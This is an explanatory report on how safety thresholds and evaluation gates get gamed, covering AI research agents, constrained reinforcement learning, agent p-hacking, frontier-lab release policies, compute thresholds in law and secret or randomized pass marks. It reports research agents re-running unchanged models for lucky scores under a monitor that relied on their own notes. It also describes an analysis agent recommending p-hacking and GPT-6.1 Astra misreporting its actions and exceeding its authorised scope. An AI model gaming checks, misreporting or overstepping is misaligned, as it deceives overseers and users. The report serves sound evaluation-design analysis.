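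The winning solution used about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Neither figure was a pass mark, and the 65% doesn't show how close the winner came to any of the gates.

In its summary of the research, Anthropic acknowledges that accepted methods may have damaged important abilities that nobody measured. If an optimizer lets scores on gated tests fall to the pass threshold, it can reduce abilities that no gate covers even further.

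### Were the safety gains real?

Winning methods close to the limit on lost ability could still make models much safer, and most of the evidence suggests that they did. For all ten failings, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on a test held out from the agents. The selected methods kept their advantage when applied to other models up to 4.7 times larger. Models trained with them also behaved better in Petri audits for almost every failing. The audits are stronger evidence than the held-out tests, because Chen and colleagues used those tests to choose among the leading methods but did not use the audits to select anything.

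These results suggest that the agents did more than learn to raise a score. But the last gains on the leaderboard may have achieved less than they seemed to. For two failings, Chen and colleagues audited a method from near the bottom of the ranking, one from the lowest tenth, one from around the middle, and the winner. The ratings run from 1 to 10, and lower is safer.

| Method | Deception | Prompt injection |
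|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| About a tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Around the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The middle-ranked methods already achieved almost all of the improvement. On deception, the top-ranked method did no better than the middle-ranked one, and the method near the bottom made the model worse even though its leaderboard score was positive. Four methods per failing are too few to tell whether real progress had stopped or only slowed.

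Using several benchmarks seems to have mattered a lot. When agents had only one prompt injection benchmark to improve, their best method closed 70.9% of the gap on it. The same method closed 2.0% of the gap on a second prompt injection test and widened it by 11.9% on a third, where the model ended up less safe than before any training.

The agents also sometimes re-ran an unchanged model in the hope of a lucky score. These re-runs made up 26 of the 39 cases of cheating, but only 1.6% of the 1,601 methods. One agent called the practice "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one flagged method, a lucky re-run of something that already worked, reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported winner.

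The true number of such attempts could be higher, because the monitor depended partly on agents writing down what they were doing, and Anthropic cautions that future models may not be so open about it. The outcome was harmless partly because the methods were scored on a ranking. Re-running a good method moved it up slightly, whereas with a pass mark the same luck could turn a failure into a pass.

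### When the training algorithm steers towards a limit

In constrained reinforcement learning, settling at the line is close to being the purpose of the algorithm. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible. The constrained version also counts unsafe events as a cost and sets a limit, d, on the average cost. A common approach is to train the system on its reward minus λ times its cost, and to adjust the penalty λ as training goes on:

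new λ = max(0, old λ + η(measured cost − d)),

where η is a small step size. Suppose the limit is 25 and η is 0.01. A measured cost of 40 raises the penalty by 0.15, so unsafe events become less attractive. A cost of 15 lowers it by 0.10, and the system has less reason to be careful. The penalty stops changing only if the cost is exactly 25, or if λ has fallen to zero and the cost stays below 25 anyway. If taking more risks would earn more reward, the rule therefore pushes the cost towards the limit from both sides.

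An early example is Safety Gym, a benchmark OpenAI released in 2019. Simulated robots had to reach goals or push objects while avoiding hazards, with a limit of 25 on each episode's cost, the benchmark's measure of unsafe behaviour. Algorithms with an adjustable penalty generally finished near the limit. Constrained policy optimization, which is designed to stay within the limit at every update, also moved the cost towards it but usually ended up above it because of errors in the algorithm's approximations.

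The designers set the limit as the acceptable cost, so finishing near it isn't evidence of cheating. But finishing there leaves no safety margin, since many individual episodes go over the limit when the average cost is 25.

Constrained preference training applies the same idea to language models. One learned model scores how helpful a response is, another scores how harmful it is, and training maximizes the first score subject to a limit on the second. The adjustable penalty should again bring the average harm score to the limit whenever caution makes responses less helpful. This expectation is based on the training rule and the robot experiments. A direct test would be to train the same model under several different limits and see whether its harm score followed each one.

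Such a test would also need a second measure of harm, because the penalty depends only on the harm score. If that score misses some kinds of harm, training could hold the score at the limit while the model's behaviour got worse.

### AI agents and the 0.05 line

Research also has a ceiling gate, because many researchers call a result statistically significant only if its p-value is below 0.05. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect. Trying different analyses until one gets under the line is called p-hacking. *Unpacking p-Hacking and Publication Bias*, by Brodeur, Carrell and colleagues, found bunching at such cutoffs in economics papers as they were first submitted to a journal, before any referee could have filtered the results.

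One careful comparison found little sign that AI agents that analyse data do the same. In *AI Coding Agents Rival Human Methodological Diversity in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues asked Claude Code and Codex to test, 20 times each, whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. The agents used data that 73 teams of human researchers had already analysed.

| | Analyses per team or run | Share of estimates that were significant |
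|---|---|---|
| Human teams (sample of 20) | about 16 | 41.5% |
| Codex | about 18 | 39.2% |
| Claude Code | about 53 | 23.1% |

The shares count significant effects in either direction and weight each team or run equally. They don't test for bunching, which would require the p-values close to 0.05. But an agent searching for significant effects should have found them more often than the human teams did, and Claude Code reported them much less often despite running three times as many analyses.

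Alizadeh and colleagues also tried to influence the agents by giving them a researcher's prior opinion, but this didn't meaningfully change their estimates or conclusions. A prompt that openly asked for confirmation substantially changed Claude Code's written conclusions but changed its estimates much less, and it had little effect on Codex. An agent can therefore declare a hypothesis supported without changing its p-values, and a histogram of p-values wouldn't show this.

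Other evidence suggests that nudging does influence agents. The website Personal Learnings summarizes an experiment on the minimum wage in which 300 agents, each primed to expect a particular answer, searched for analyses that supported it. This account is brief and second-hand, so it deserves less weight than the null result. The experiment also concerns the direction of an effect rather than the 0.05 threshold.

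The most direct test is *Do Claude Code and Codex P-hack?* (2026), in which Asher and co-authors ran 640 sessions. Two later papers give accounts of its findings that are hard to reconcile. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) cites it as evidence that automated AI scientists p-hack often and without human direction. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) reports that it found coding agents refused to p-hack, but that people could get around the refusals by presenting the request as something legitimate.

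Agents have also written whole papers without human guidance. Digital Humanities Now's *Claude Code 35* introduces a study of 651 such papers, which the APE project at the Social Catalyst Lab produced to estimate the effects of public policies. Its title is a question about whether the agents p-hack. In a post on Personal Learnings, the economist Scott Cunningham describes the project's agents as cautious in their claims and honest about what they find. He knows the papers, but cautiously written papers could still contain many p-values just under 0.05. A count of the test results on either side of that threshold would be much better evidence.

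The clearest reports of p-hacking with AI come from Meta, where people wanted particular results. Daley and colleagues describe an agent that Meta's staff use to analyse A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on different groups of users. In "a number of sessions", the agent recommended p-hacking techniques such as leaving out days with unfavourable readings. Some users explicitly asked for such techniques, including one who wanted to know whether the new version had a significant effect in any seven-day period.

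A request like that can easily succeed by chance. If the new version has no effect, the probability that at least one week of a four-week test looks significant is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. The probability is higher if the agent can pick any of the test's 22 overlapping seven-day periods. The agent can check them all in seconds, where an analyst might once have needed hours.

Meta had designed the system so that fixed software calculated every number and the language model chose which analyses to run. The numbers in a p-hacked result could all be correct, because the distortion came from the choice of days. The report doesn't count the sessions, so readers can't tell how common the behaviour was. Both the agent and the user contributed to it.

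Another experiment shows that a narrow pass can mean little when someone has picked it from many attempts. Thomas and colleagues gave language models two classification tasks with no real effect to find, and tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on each of 20 models. In one task, a model judged on which of two days a person had eaten fewer calories. A combination counted as producing a false effect if the model chose the second day at least 53% of the time. Whenever a combination produced a false effect, they checked whether it also did so on the next model released.

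False effects disappeared in 72.7% of cases on the calorie task and 73.9% on the other task, spotting peer reviews written by AI. In a follow-up that Thomas and colleagues had registered in advance, 6 of 7 false effects disappeared on the next model. The 27% that survived on the calorie task is about what luck alone would produce, so it need not reflect a lasting bias in the prompts. The task used 100 pairs of days, and in about 31% of runs, a model choosing at random would pick the second day at least 53 times.

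## Do release decisions on AI models turn on a cutoff?

Release decisions on the largest AI models rarely depend on a single score. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind describe the thresholds in their safety policies mostly in words, and people inside each company judge whether a model has crossed one. Crossing a threshold usually leads to stronger safeguards, and the release can still go ahead. Fixed numbers are more common in law, where the amount of computation used to train a model can determine the developer's duties.

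### What the companies' policies require

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of 12 companies. Most of these policies describe dangerous capabilities and use test results to decide whether a model has them. These limits are ceilings in this report's terms, but few of them are scores.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, has four thresholds. A model crosses one if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, and sets two levels for each. A model at the High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one at the Critical level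 could open up new routes, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose severe risks unless the company adds protections.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | All relevant evidence, with no list of tests fixed in advance | Capability tests and expert judgement | Early-warning tests, then a wider assessment |
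| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee | An internal governance body |
| What crossing leads to | Stronger safeguards, and delay in some competitive situations | Safeguards before deployment at High, and during development as well at Critical | A plan for extra protections |

Google DeepMind comes closest to using a score. In the first version of its framework, Google DeepMind (2024) described tests that would alert staff when a model was approaching a critical level. After an alert, the company plans protections, taking into account the model's benefits as well as its risks. Google DeepMind (2025) added that staff also analyse the model's capabilities more broadly and decide explicitly whether the risk is acceptable. According to a third-party summary, ConductAtlas' *Google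 DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, an internal body must also approve a documented argument that the model is safe enough (a safety case) before the company deploys the model widely.

OpenAI's framework doesn't detail its capability tests, according to the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. Anthropic says in its policy that it can't yet specify which tests will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. It publishes a risk report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the argument in the report or analysis is good enough. If that argument depends heavily on the claim that competitors' models create much of the risk anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight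 body, must also approve it.

Even if a model clearly crosses a threshold, Anthropic isn't obliged to stop. The policy commits the company to delaying a highly capable model in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has a clear lead and can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In the second, all relevant competitors can make such an argument, and Anthropic's protections aren't yet as good as theirs. Anthropic says it may also pause in other circumstances.

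### A threshold with numbers in it

Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes numbers. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. The threshold is also crossed if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is plausibly a substantial cause.

Anthropic measures progress by multiplication, so if AI systems normally improve ninefold in a year on some measure, doubling the speed means improving 81-fold in a year, which is two years of normal progress. To count as doubled, the new rate must be twice the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also twice the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.

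Suppose, with invented figures, that progress would now be threefold a year without AI's help but is actually ninefold, and that the fastest past rate was also ninefold. AI has then doubled the speed of research, because ninefold progress would take two years without it (3 × 3 = 9). But progress is no faster than its past best, so the threshold hasn't been reached.

A developer can't train a model to fall just below a threshold like this, since no test measures how fast progress would have been without AI. Someone has to estimate that rate, which gives the company wide discretion to reach the answer it prefers. Anthropic (2026) concluded in a February update that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of this threshold, but acknowledged that ruling it out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the model's risk of sabotage.

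A company can also assume that a model has crossed the threshold. In December 2025, OpenAI announced that it was planning as though its new models could pose a High risk (Coulton, 2025, in *OpenAI*). If the same safeguards apply on both sides of the threshold, the developer gains nothing by keeping a model just below it.

### How OpenAI decided on two Astra models

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with restrictions after the model crossed the threshold for Critical cyber capability. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, based on internal test results and expert assessments. *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, confirmed that Astra was OpenAI's first model at that level. OpenAI began a limited release two days later. Axios reported that only a small group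 of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities.

The framework had called for OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI had not specified any when it wrote the framework, so it had to work out what the threshold required when one of its models might already have crossed it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes plans for stronger monitoring, alignment and containment throughout training. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) put the overhead of the new monitoring at about 20% of computing. OpenAI also paused some of its training for two weeks.

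The Critical threshold therefore took OpenAI time and computing and lost it some potential customers, so it had a reason to keep Astra below the line or to argue that it was. OpenAI instead declared itself that Astra had crossed the threshold. This is only one decision, and OpenAI made it in the weeks after its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, when a claim that Astra was safe would have met a lot of suspicion. A Critical rating is also publicity for a model's power, which may have offset some of the drawbacks.

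OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after it fell short of a minimum standard. The company had planned to release the model in October 2026, but internal tests showed that it was more deceptive than its predecessor. In some tests it inaccurately described what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and reporting its work to the user (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

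Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* describes the trade-off behind the failing result. The new model was less likely to give up before finishing a task, but more likely to carry on without asking permission and to use outside tools when that could be unsafe.

The public accounts don't give a numerical threshold, so nobody outside OpenAI can work out how far below it the model scored. Jain's "didn't quite" suggests a near miss. A company that always found a way to pass models that narrowly failed would have released this one, particularly with its developer conference coming up. OpenAI plans to investigate the cause and keep refining the underlying model. If a later version passes, outsiders won't be able to tell whether it passed easily or barely.

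The standard that stopped the release also wasn't one of the framework's three categories of dangerous capability, so a reader who knew only those published thresholds could not have predicted the decision.

OpenAI has since added more checks that depend on judgement. On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any major reinforcement learning run. It described full safety cases as something OpenAI was still working towards. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model needed a safety review before moving from research to employee use, and another before public release.

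Outsiders now produce more of the evidence. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will examine OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside the company. They will assess and report, while OpenAI's own safety group and a board committee review the decisions.

### Compute thresholds in law

Some laws set an exact cutoff for the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission and assess and reduce the risks, but it can argue that its model is an exception.

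American measures have used a threshold ten times higher. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's SB 53 uses the same figure and has been in force since January 1, 2026, according to the website TensorFeed. It puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. OpenAI uses the Californian and European definitions to decide which models its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers.

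None of these thresholds blocks a release, but each is a notch, because one more operation can bring a new set of duties. Developers near a threshold can easily stay below it. For example, one that planned to use 1.02 × 10²⁵ operations could stop at 0.99 × 10²⁵, cutting its training computation by about 3%, probably with little effect on the model. The companies with the largest models have less reason to do this because they would have to give up most of their computation.

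Nobody appears to have shown that models cluster just under either line. This would be hard to test because many companies keep their training computation secret, so researchers have to estimate it. If an estimate can be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, a model trained with 0.9 × 10²⁵ operations could appear anywhere from 0.45 to 1.8 × 10²⁵. Errors that large would spread a cluster across both sides of the line, so the lack of evidence for bunching is only weak evidence against it.

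### Other numerical lines

The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) also sets thresholds on test results. Yellow lines serve as early warnings, and red lines mark risks that nobody should accept. A model that crosses a yellow line should have stronger protections and a controlled release, and if it crosses a red line, its development or deployment should stop. The laboratory found that most models crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation, but none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or any red line.

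The laboratory tested models that other companies had already built, and the models' release didn't depend on the results. The developers had no reason to aim for the yellow lines, so a histogram of the scores would be unlikely to show bunching. The histogram could serve as a comparison if a regulator later adopted the same lines.

OpenAI has proposed industry-wide capability limits based on a measurable quantity. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30, 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, and for developers to prove their safeguards are adequate before crossing each threshold. The first threshold would focus on whether people can reliably monitor what a model is doing. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces the idea of such limits to an essay that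 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published eight days before the proposal.

OpenAI suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text. For a text of N tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th token before seeing it. A perplexity of 16 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between 16 equally likely tokens.

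OpenAI didn't propose a numerical cutoff, and one would be hard to apply across companies. Suppose two models give the same probability to a passage, but one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 200. If the first model's perplexity is 16, the second's is 4, because the same total uncertainty is spread over twice as many tokens. Pachocki acknowledges that values are hard to compare between laboratories, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI published its results but calculated them with internal code, so outsiders can't check them.

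Perplexity also doesn't capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A developer could keep a model's perplexity just within a limit while making the model more capable in ways the limit doesn't cover, much as Nvidia did with the H20 chip.

### Fixed lines or judgement?

The main argument for a fixed cutoff is that it prevents a company from deciding what counts as failure after seeing the result. Employees, regulators and journalists can compare the score with the cutoff and object if the company ignores it. When the decision depends on judgement, the people judging may also be responsible for the company's revenue, a conflict of interest like that of the pollution auditors in Gujarat. The analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* approves of much in that company's latest update but criticises its continued reliance on internal judgement with limited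 external accountability.

Anthropic's 2023 policy came closer to using fixed cutoffs, relying on tests chosen in advance. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced them with a requirement to make a positive case that a model was far enough from the threshold. It explained that such tests could miss new risks or be stricter than the danger justified, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. A person who looks at all the evidence can also discount a score that seems too good, which an automatic gate can't do.

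The disagreement over Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy is partly about whether a company would keep a strict promise under pressure. The research organisation GovAI concludes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it is better to be honest about constraints than to retain commitments a company won't follow. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, however, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes flexibility as the new policy's fundamental design principle and argues that the change broke promises many people had relied on.

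OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a company can stop a release on judgement, without a published number. But the decision followed a summer of public incidents, so it is weak evidence of how a company would judge a borderline model without public scrutiny. Relying on judgement may also move the bunching from scores to verdicts. Instead of many models scoring 90, companies might often report that a model is close to a threshold but not past it. Opus 4.6 fits that pattern but GPT-6 Astra doesn't, and two cases are too few to show whether the pattern is common.

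Anthropic recognises in its policy that developers may disagree about what makes a good assessment. It suggests that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which safety arguments are adequate, which would keep the flexibility and take the decision away from the developer.

### Moving the line

Unlike Pakistani taxpayers and New York students, a developer that controls the cutoff can move it, or change what the score measures, without changing the model.

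The earlier worked example shows how this would affect bunching. Release was worth 10, raising a score by d points cost 0.1d², and the pass mark was 90. Suppose each developer can also redefine its own pass mark so that its model passes, losing trust worth 3. A developer whose model scores 85 would still improve it, because reaching 90 costs 2.5, but one whose model scores 84 would move the pass mark instead, because reaching 90 costs 3.6.

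If 40 models start at each whole-number score from 70 to 99, the option to move the line reduces the number at exactly 90 from 440 to 240. Another 600 models, with scores from 70 to 84, are released without improvement. Without that option, 200 of them would have been improved to 90 and the other 400 would never have been released. The released models are therefore less safe on average, even though there is less bunching at 90. The fixed penalty of 3 for moving the line is a simplification, since a large change would probably damage trust more than a small one.

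Companies have often changed their thresholds, and have usually published a reason.

| Date | Change | The company's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic made its threshold for self-replicating AI a checkpoint that leads to more testing, without automatically requiring stronger safeguards | The abilities it had described would not need those safeguards |
| October 2024 | Anthropic extended the longest gap between full evaluations from three months to six | Frequent deadlines left too little time for thorough testing |
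| April 2025 | OpenAI moved persuasion out of its framework | The risks did not fit its criteria for severe harm |
| May 2025 | Anthropic excluded more kinds of insider from the threats its ASL-3 security standard must withstand | These insiders did not significantly affect the risks at that level |
| February 2026 | Anthropic separated what it would do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry | If careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace |
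| July 2026 | Anthropic specified that steady or slowing progress would not cross its automated research threshold, even if AI was making progress much faster than it would otherwise be | Steady progress would not signal runaway acceleration |

The change to the evaluation schedule is the clearest case of a developer missing a requirement and then relaxing it. In its 2024 review, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest evaluations three days late, and its new policy doubled the interval between evaluations. The delay did no obvious harm, and the extra time may well have improved the tests, but the company that missed the deadline also set the new one.

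The timing of the May 2025 change looks worse because it came eight days before Anthropic first applied the ASL-3 standard to a model, Claude Opus 4. Anthropic argued that the main danger at that level came from large numbers of users getting around a model's safeguards, rather than a few employees stealing it. That may be correct, but the change also meant that the company had less to prove when it declared that it had met the standard.

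In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz accepts that society must deal with many aspects of AI persuasion, but argues that OpenAI should still track it. OpenAI's original Critical level for persuasion described a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests.

Changes can also make a policy stricter. In April 2026 Google DeepMind added a new set of tracked capability levels to its framework, an improvement according to the outside analysis of version 3.1. OpenAI began rewriting its framework when Astra neared the Critical threshold, and the measures it announced at the time added monitoring. When a company changes a threshold just as a model approaches it, that is a reason to look closer, but not proof that the company lowered its standards.

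The best way to check whether a rule change decided a model's release is to apply the old rule to that model. If the model would have passed under both versions, the change wasn't decisive. Anthropic makes this easier by keeping its earlier policies online and listing each change with its reasons. But when a threshold is written in words, someone has to judge whether the model would have crossed the old one, and most of the evidence they would need is inside the company.

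## Would a secret or randomized threshold help?

Developers can stop exactly at the threshold only if they know where it is, so one proposed remedy is to keep it secret or set it at random. In the worked example, this breaks up much of the bunching, but it doesn't make developers raise their scores any more in total, and repeated testing soon undoes the effect. Drawing the test questions at random is a better defence against training on the test, although a developer who knows the threshold can still aim for it.

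### Three designs

An evaluator can set a fixed threshold, such as 91, and keep it secret. It can instead randomize the threshold by publishing a range, such as 85 to 95, and drawing the threshold from that range after developers have submitted their models. A third option is to publish a fixed threshold of 90 but draw the test questions at random from a large pool, so developers know the required score but not the questions.

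A company that sets its own threshold knows what it is, so keeping it secret requires an outside evaluator or a separate team. Secrecy is easier inside a research loop, where the people running the search can withhold the pass/fail result from the program. Chen and colleagues instead told the agents about the floor in their capability gate and returned a pass or fail after every run.

### A line drawn between 85 and 95

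Take the earlier example, in which release is worth 10 and raising a score by d points costs 0.1d², but suppose the threshold is equally likely to fall anywhere from 85 to 95. Within that range, each extra point adds 10 percentage points to the chance of passing, which is worth 1 to the developer. After a gain of d points, further improvement costs 0.2d per point, which reaches 1 when d is 5. Developers whose models start anywhere from 85 to 90 therefore all raise their scores by 5 points.

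The weakest and strongest models are exceptions. Raising a model from 82.5 to 87.5 would cost its developer 2.5 for a one-in-four chance of winning 10. That only breaks even, so developers with models that start lower give up. A model that starts above 90 needs fewer than 5 points to reach 95, where it is certain to pass, so its developer stops there.

| Score with no gate | Final score, line fixed at 90 | Final score, line drawn from 85–95 | Chance of passing the drawn line |
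|---|---|---|---|
| 81 | 90 | 81 | 0 |
| 84 | 90 | 89 | 40% |
| 86 | 90 | 91 | 60% |
| 88 | 90 | 93 | 80% |
| 90 | 90 | 95 | 100% |
| 93 | 93 | 95 | 100% |
| 96 | 96 | 96 | 100% |

With 40 models at each whole-number starting score, the fixed threshold leaves 440 models at exactly 90. The random threshold leaves a smaller cluster of 240 at exactly 95, the top of the range, and 40 at each score from 88 to 94. If the odds of drawing each threshold tapered off towards 95 instead of stopping there, that cluster would spread into a broad hump.

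A secret threshold at first has the same effect as a randomized one, because developers who believe it could be anywhere from 85 to 95 make the same choices as they would if it were drawn at random from that range.

A randomized threshold breaks up bunching only if its range is wide compared with how far developers are willing to raise their scores. If the evaluator drew the threshold from a range of 5 points or less, every developer who responded would aim for the top of the range, as if the threshold were fixed there. The range must be wider when release is worth more. When release is worth 40 instead of 10, even the range from 85 to 95 is too narrow, and every developer who responds ends up with a model at 95.

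### Why the total doesn't change

Suppose starting scores are spread evenly, with one model per point. Under the fixed line, models that start between 80 and 90 rise by 5 points on average, for a total gain of 50 points across all models. Under the random line, models that start between 82.5 and 90 rise by 5 points each, for 37.5 points, and models that start between 90 and 95 add another 12.5, so the total is also 50.

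This is no coincidence. Let V be the value of release, k the cost coefficient and F(s) the chance that a score of s will pass. The best expected payoff for a developer whose model starts at s₀ is

U(s₀) = max over s of [V·F(s) − k(s − s₀)²].

Now raise s₀ slightly. The developer might change s in response, but s was already the best choice, so a tiny change in it makes almost no difference to the payoff. The only effect that counts is that the model has less far to go. Economists call this the envelope theorem, and here it gives

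U′(s₀) = 2k(s − s₀).

Each model's rise, s − s₀, is therefore U′(s₀)/(2k). Adding up the rises over evenly spread starting scores means integrating U′, which gives the difference between U at the top and U at the bottom. A model that starts far below the range gets nothing, and one that starts far above it gets V. So

total rise = V/(2k) = 10/0.2 = 50.

F has dropped out, so the total improvement is the same under any rule for drawing the line. Randomizing does change which models improve. In this example, models that start below 85 rise by 25 model-points less than under the fixed line, and models that start above 85 rise by 25 more.

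The result depends on several assumptions. If most models start in the low 80s, a random line produces less improvement than a fixed line at 90, because many of their developers give up. If most start around 90, the random line produces more. The result also assumes quadratic costs. If d points instead cost 0.01d³, so that ten points still cost 10, a fixed line would again produce 50 model-points, but the random line would produce about 63, because when costs rise steeply, improving many models a little costs less than improving a few a lot. Finally, the result assumes that developers care only about their average payoff, know the odds and get a single verdict.

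If developers raise their scores only by training on imitations of the test, the random threshold produces 50 model-points of false improvement, the same as the fixed threshold. It also removes the sharp bunching that would have given an investigator a reason to look.

### Retesting and leaks

A random threshold is easy to beat if the evaluator draws a new one for every attempt. If thresholds are drawn uniformly between 85 and 95, a model that scores 87.5 each time has a one in four chance of passing any single attempt, but its chance of passing at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or 94%. It only has to reach the lowest of the ten thresholds, which on average is about 85.9.

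Developers who expect ten free attempts will therefore aim lower. With a single draw, a developer whose model starts at 85 would raise it to 90 and pass half the time. With ten draws, the same developer would raise it only to about 87.8 and pass 96% of the time. By the same envelope argument, the total rise across all models is still 50, but more of the effort goes into models that finish near the bottom of the range. An automated search that submits 150 candidates barely needs to raise their scores. Even if each scores only 85.5, the chance that at least one passes is over 99.9%.

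If the evaluator instead draws a secret threshold at random once and keeps it for all of a developer's attempts, the developer can find it by bisection. Suppose the threshold is between 85 and 95. The developer first submits a model that scores 90. If it passes, the threshold is between 85 and 90, and the next model should score 87.5. If it fails, the next should score 92.5. Each verdict halves the range, so seven verdicts narrow ten points to less than a tenth of a point. Noise in the test or poor control over the scores makes this slower.

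A secret threshold can also leak without anyone probing for it. Suppose 20 models have scores scattered at random between 85 and 95, and both the scores and the verdicts are public. The threshold must lie between the highest failing score and the lowest passing one, which will be only about 0.9 points apart on average. Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, dismiss secrecy as a practical solution partly because some information is bound to leak over time. An evaluator can at least watch for scores piling up just above the threshold, which would mean that somebody has probably learned where it is.

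### Reusing a test without wearing it out

Each score an evaluator returns also reveals some information about the questions. A developer can make many small, arbitrary changes to a model, keep those that raise the score, and gradually fit the model to those particular questions. Organizers of machine learning competitions have the same problem, because participants submit many times against one hidden test set.

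In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) proposed a leaderboard algorithm that reveals less to participants. It shows a new score only when a submission beats the participant's previous best by more than a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. On a 500-prompt safety test with a margin of 2 points, a change that gained three more acceptable responses would leave the displayed score the same, so the developer couldn't tell it from a useless change. Blum and Hardt proved that the leaderboard stays accurate even when each submission depends on earlier results, and the algorithm also held up on submissions from a real competition and against deliberate attacks.

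The protection is weaker against someone with several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the test data needed to keep the error below ε grows roughly as M/ε³, where M is the number of accounts. Ten accounts therefore require about ten times as much data as one, and halving the error requires about eight times as much.

Thresholdout, a method from *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), uses two sets of questions, one open to the developer and one hidden. When the developer asks for a score, Thresholdout calculates it on both sets. If the two scores are close, it returns the open-set score, which the developer could have worked out anyway. If they differ by more than a slightly randomized amount, it returns the hidden-set score with some noise added. The developer therefore learns about the hidden questions mainly when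 the model has overfitted to the open ones. This protection holds no matter how the developer chooses what to try next, up to a limit on the number of queries.

Either method would make a pass on a reused test more believable, because the score would stay close to the model's score on fresh questions of the same kind. But neither hides the pass mark, so a developer who really improves a model can still stop at 90. Neither method detects a model that has learned the style of the test, either.

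### Drawing the questions at random

Random questions work best when the pool is broader than any single test. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues model an evaluator who knows about only some of the tasks that matter to the public, and a developer who may know about others. If the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks, the developer has no reason to work on anything else. But when the task is drawn at random from a private pool, the developer does best to prepare for every task that might plausibly come up, including some the evaluator has never thought of.

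That last benefit depends on the developer overestimating the evaluator. It fades as the developer sees more draws and learns what the pool really contains. Truong and colleagues prove an upper limit on the resulting loss, which grows in proportion to

m/(m + N),

where m is the number of tasks the developer has seen and N is the number that matter. With 400 tasks in all, the limit reaches half its maximum after 25 rounds of 16 tasks, or after 100 rounds of 4. Smaller draws leak more slowly but give noisier scores. A 4-task score has about twice the random error of a 16-task score.

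In their model, evaluators can recover most of the lost benefit by finding and filling gaps in the pool, for example after users report failures that the tests missed. Truong and colleagues simulated this with 400 questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark and an evaluator who could at first test only four of the eight skills involved. Without corrections, the developer's training drifted steadily away from what the public needed, but with them the drift peaked and then shrank. Results were worst when the evaluator published many tasks and rarely updated the pool, which they say is how many benchmarks operate. No real developer took part, so the simulation illustrates the theory but doesn't show how companies would respond.

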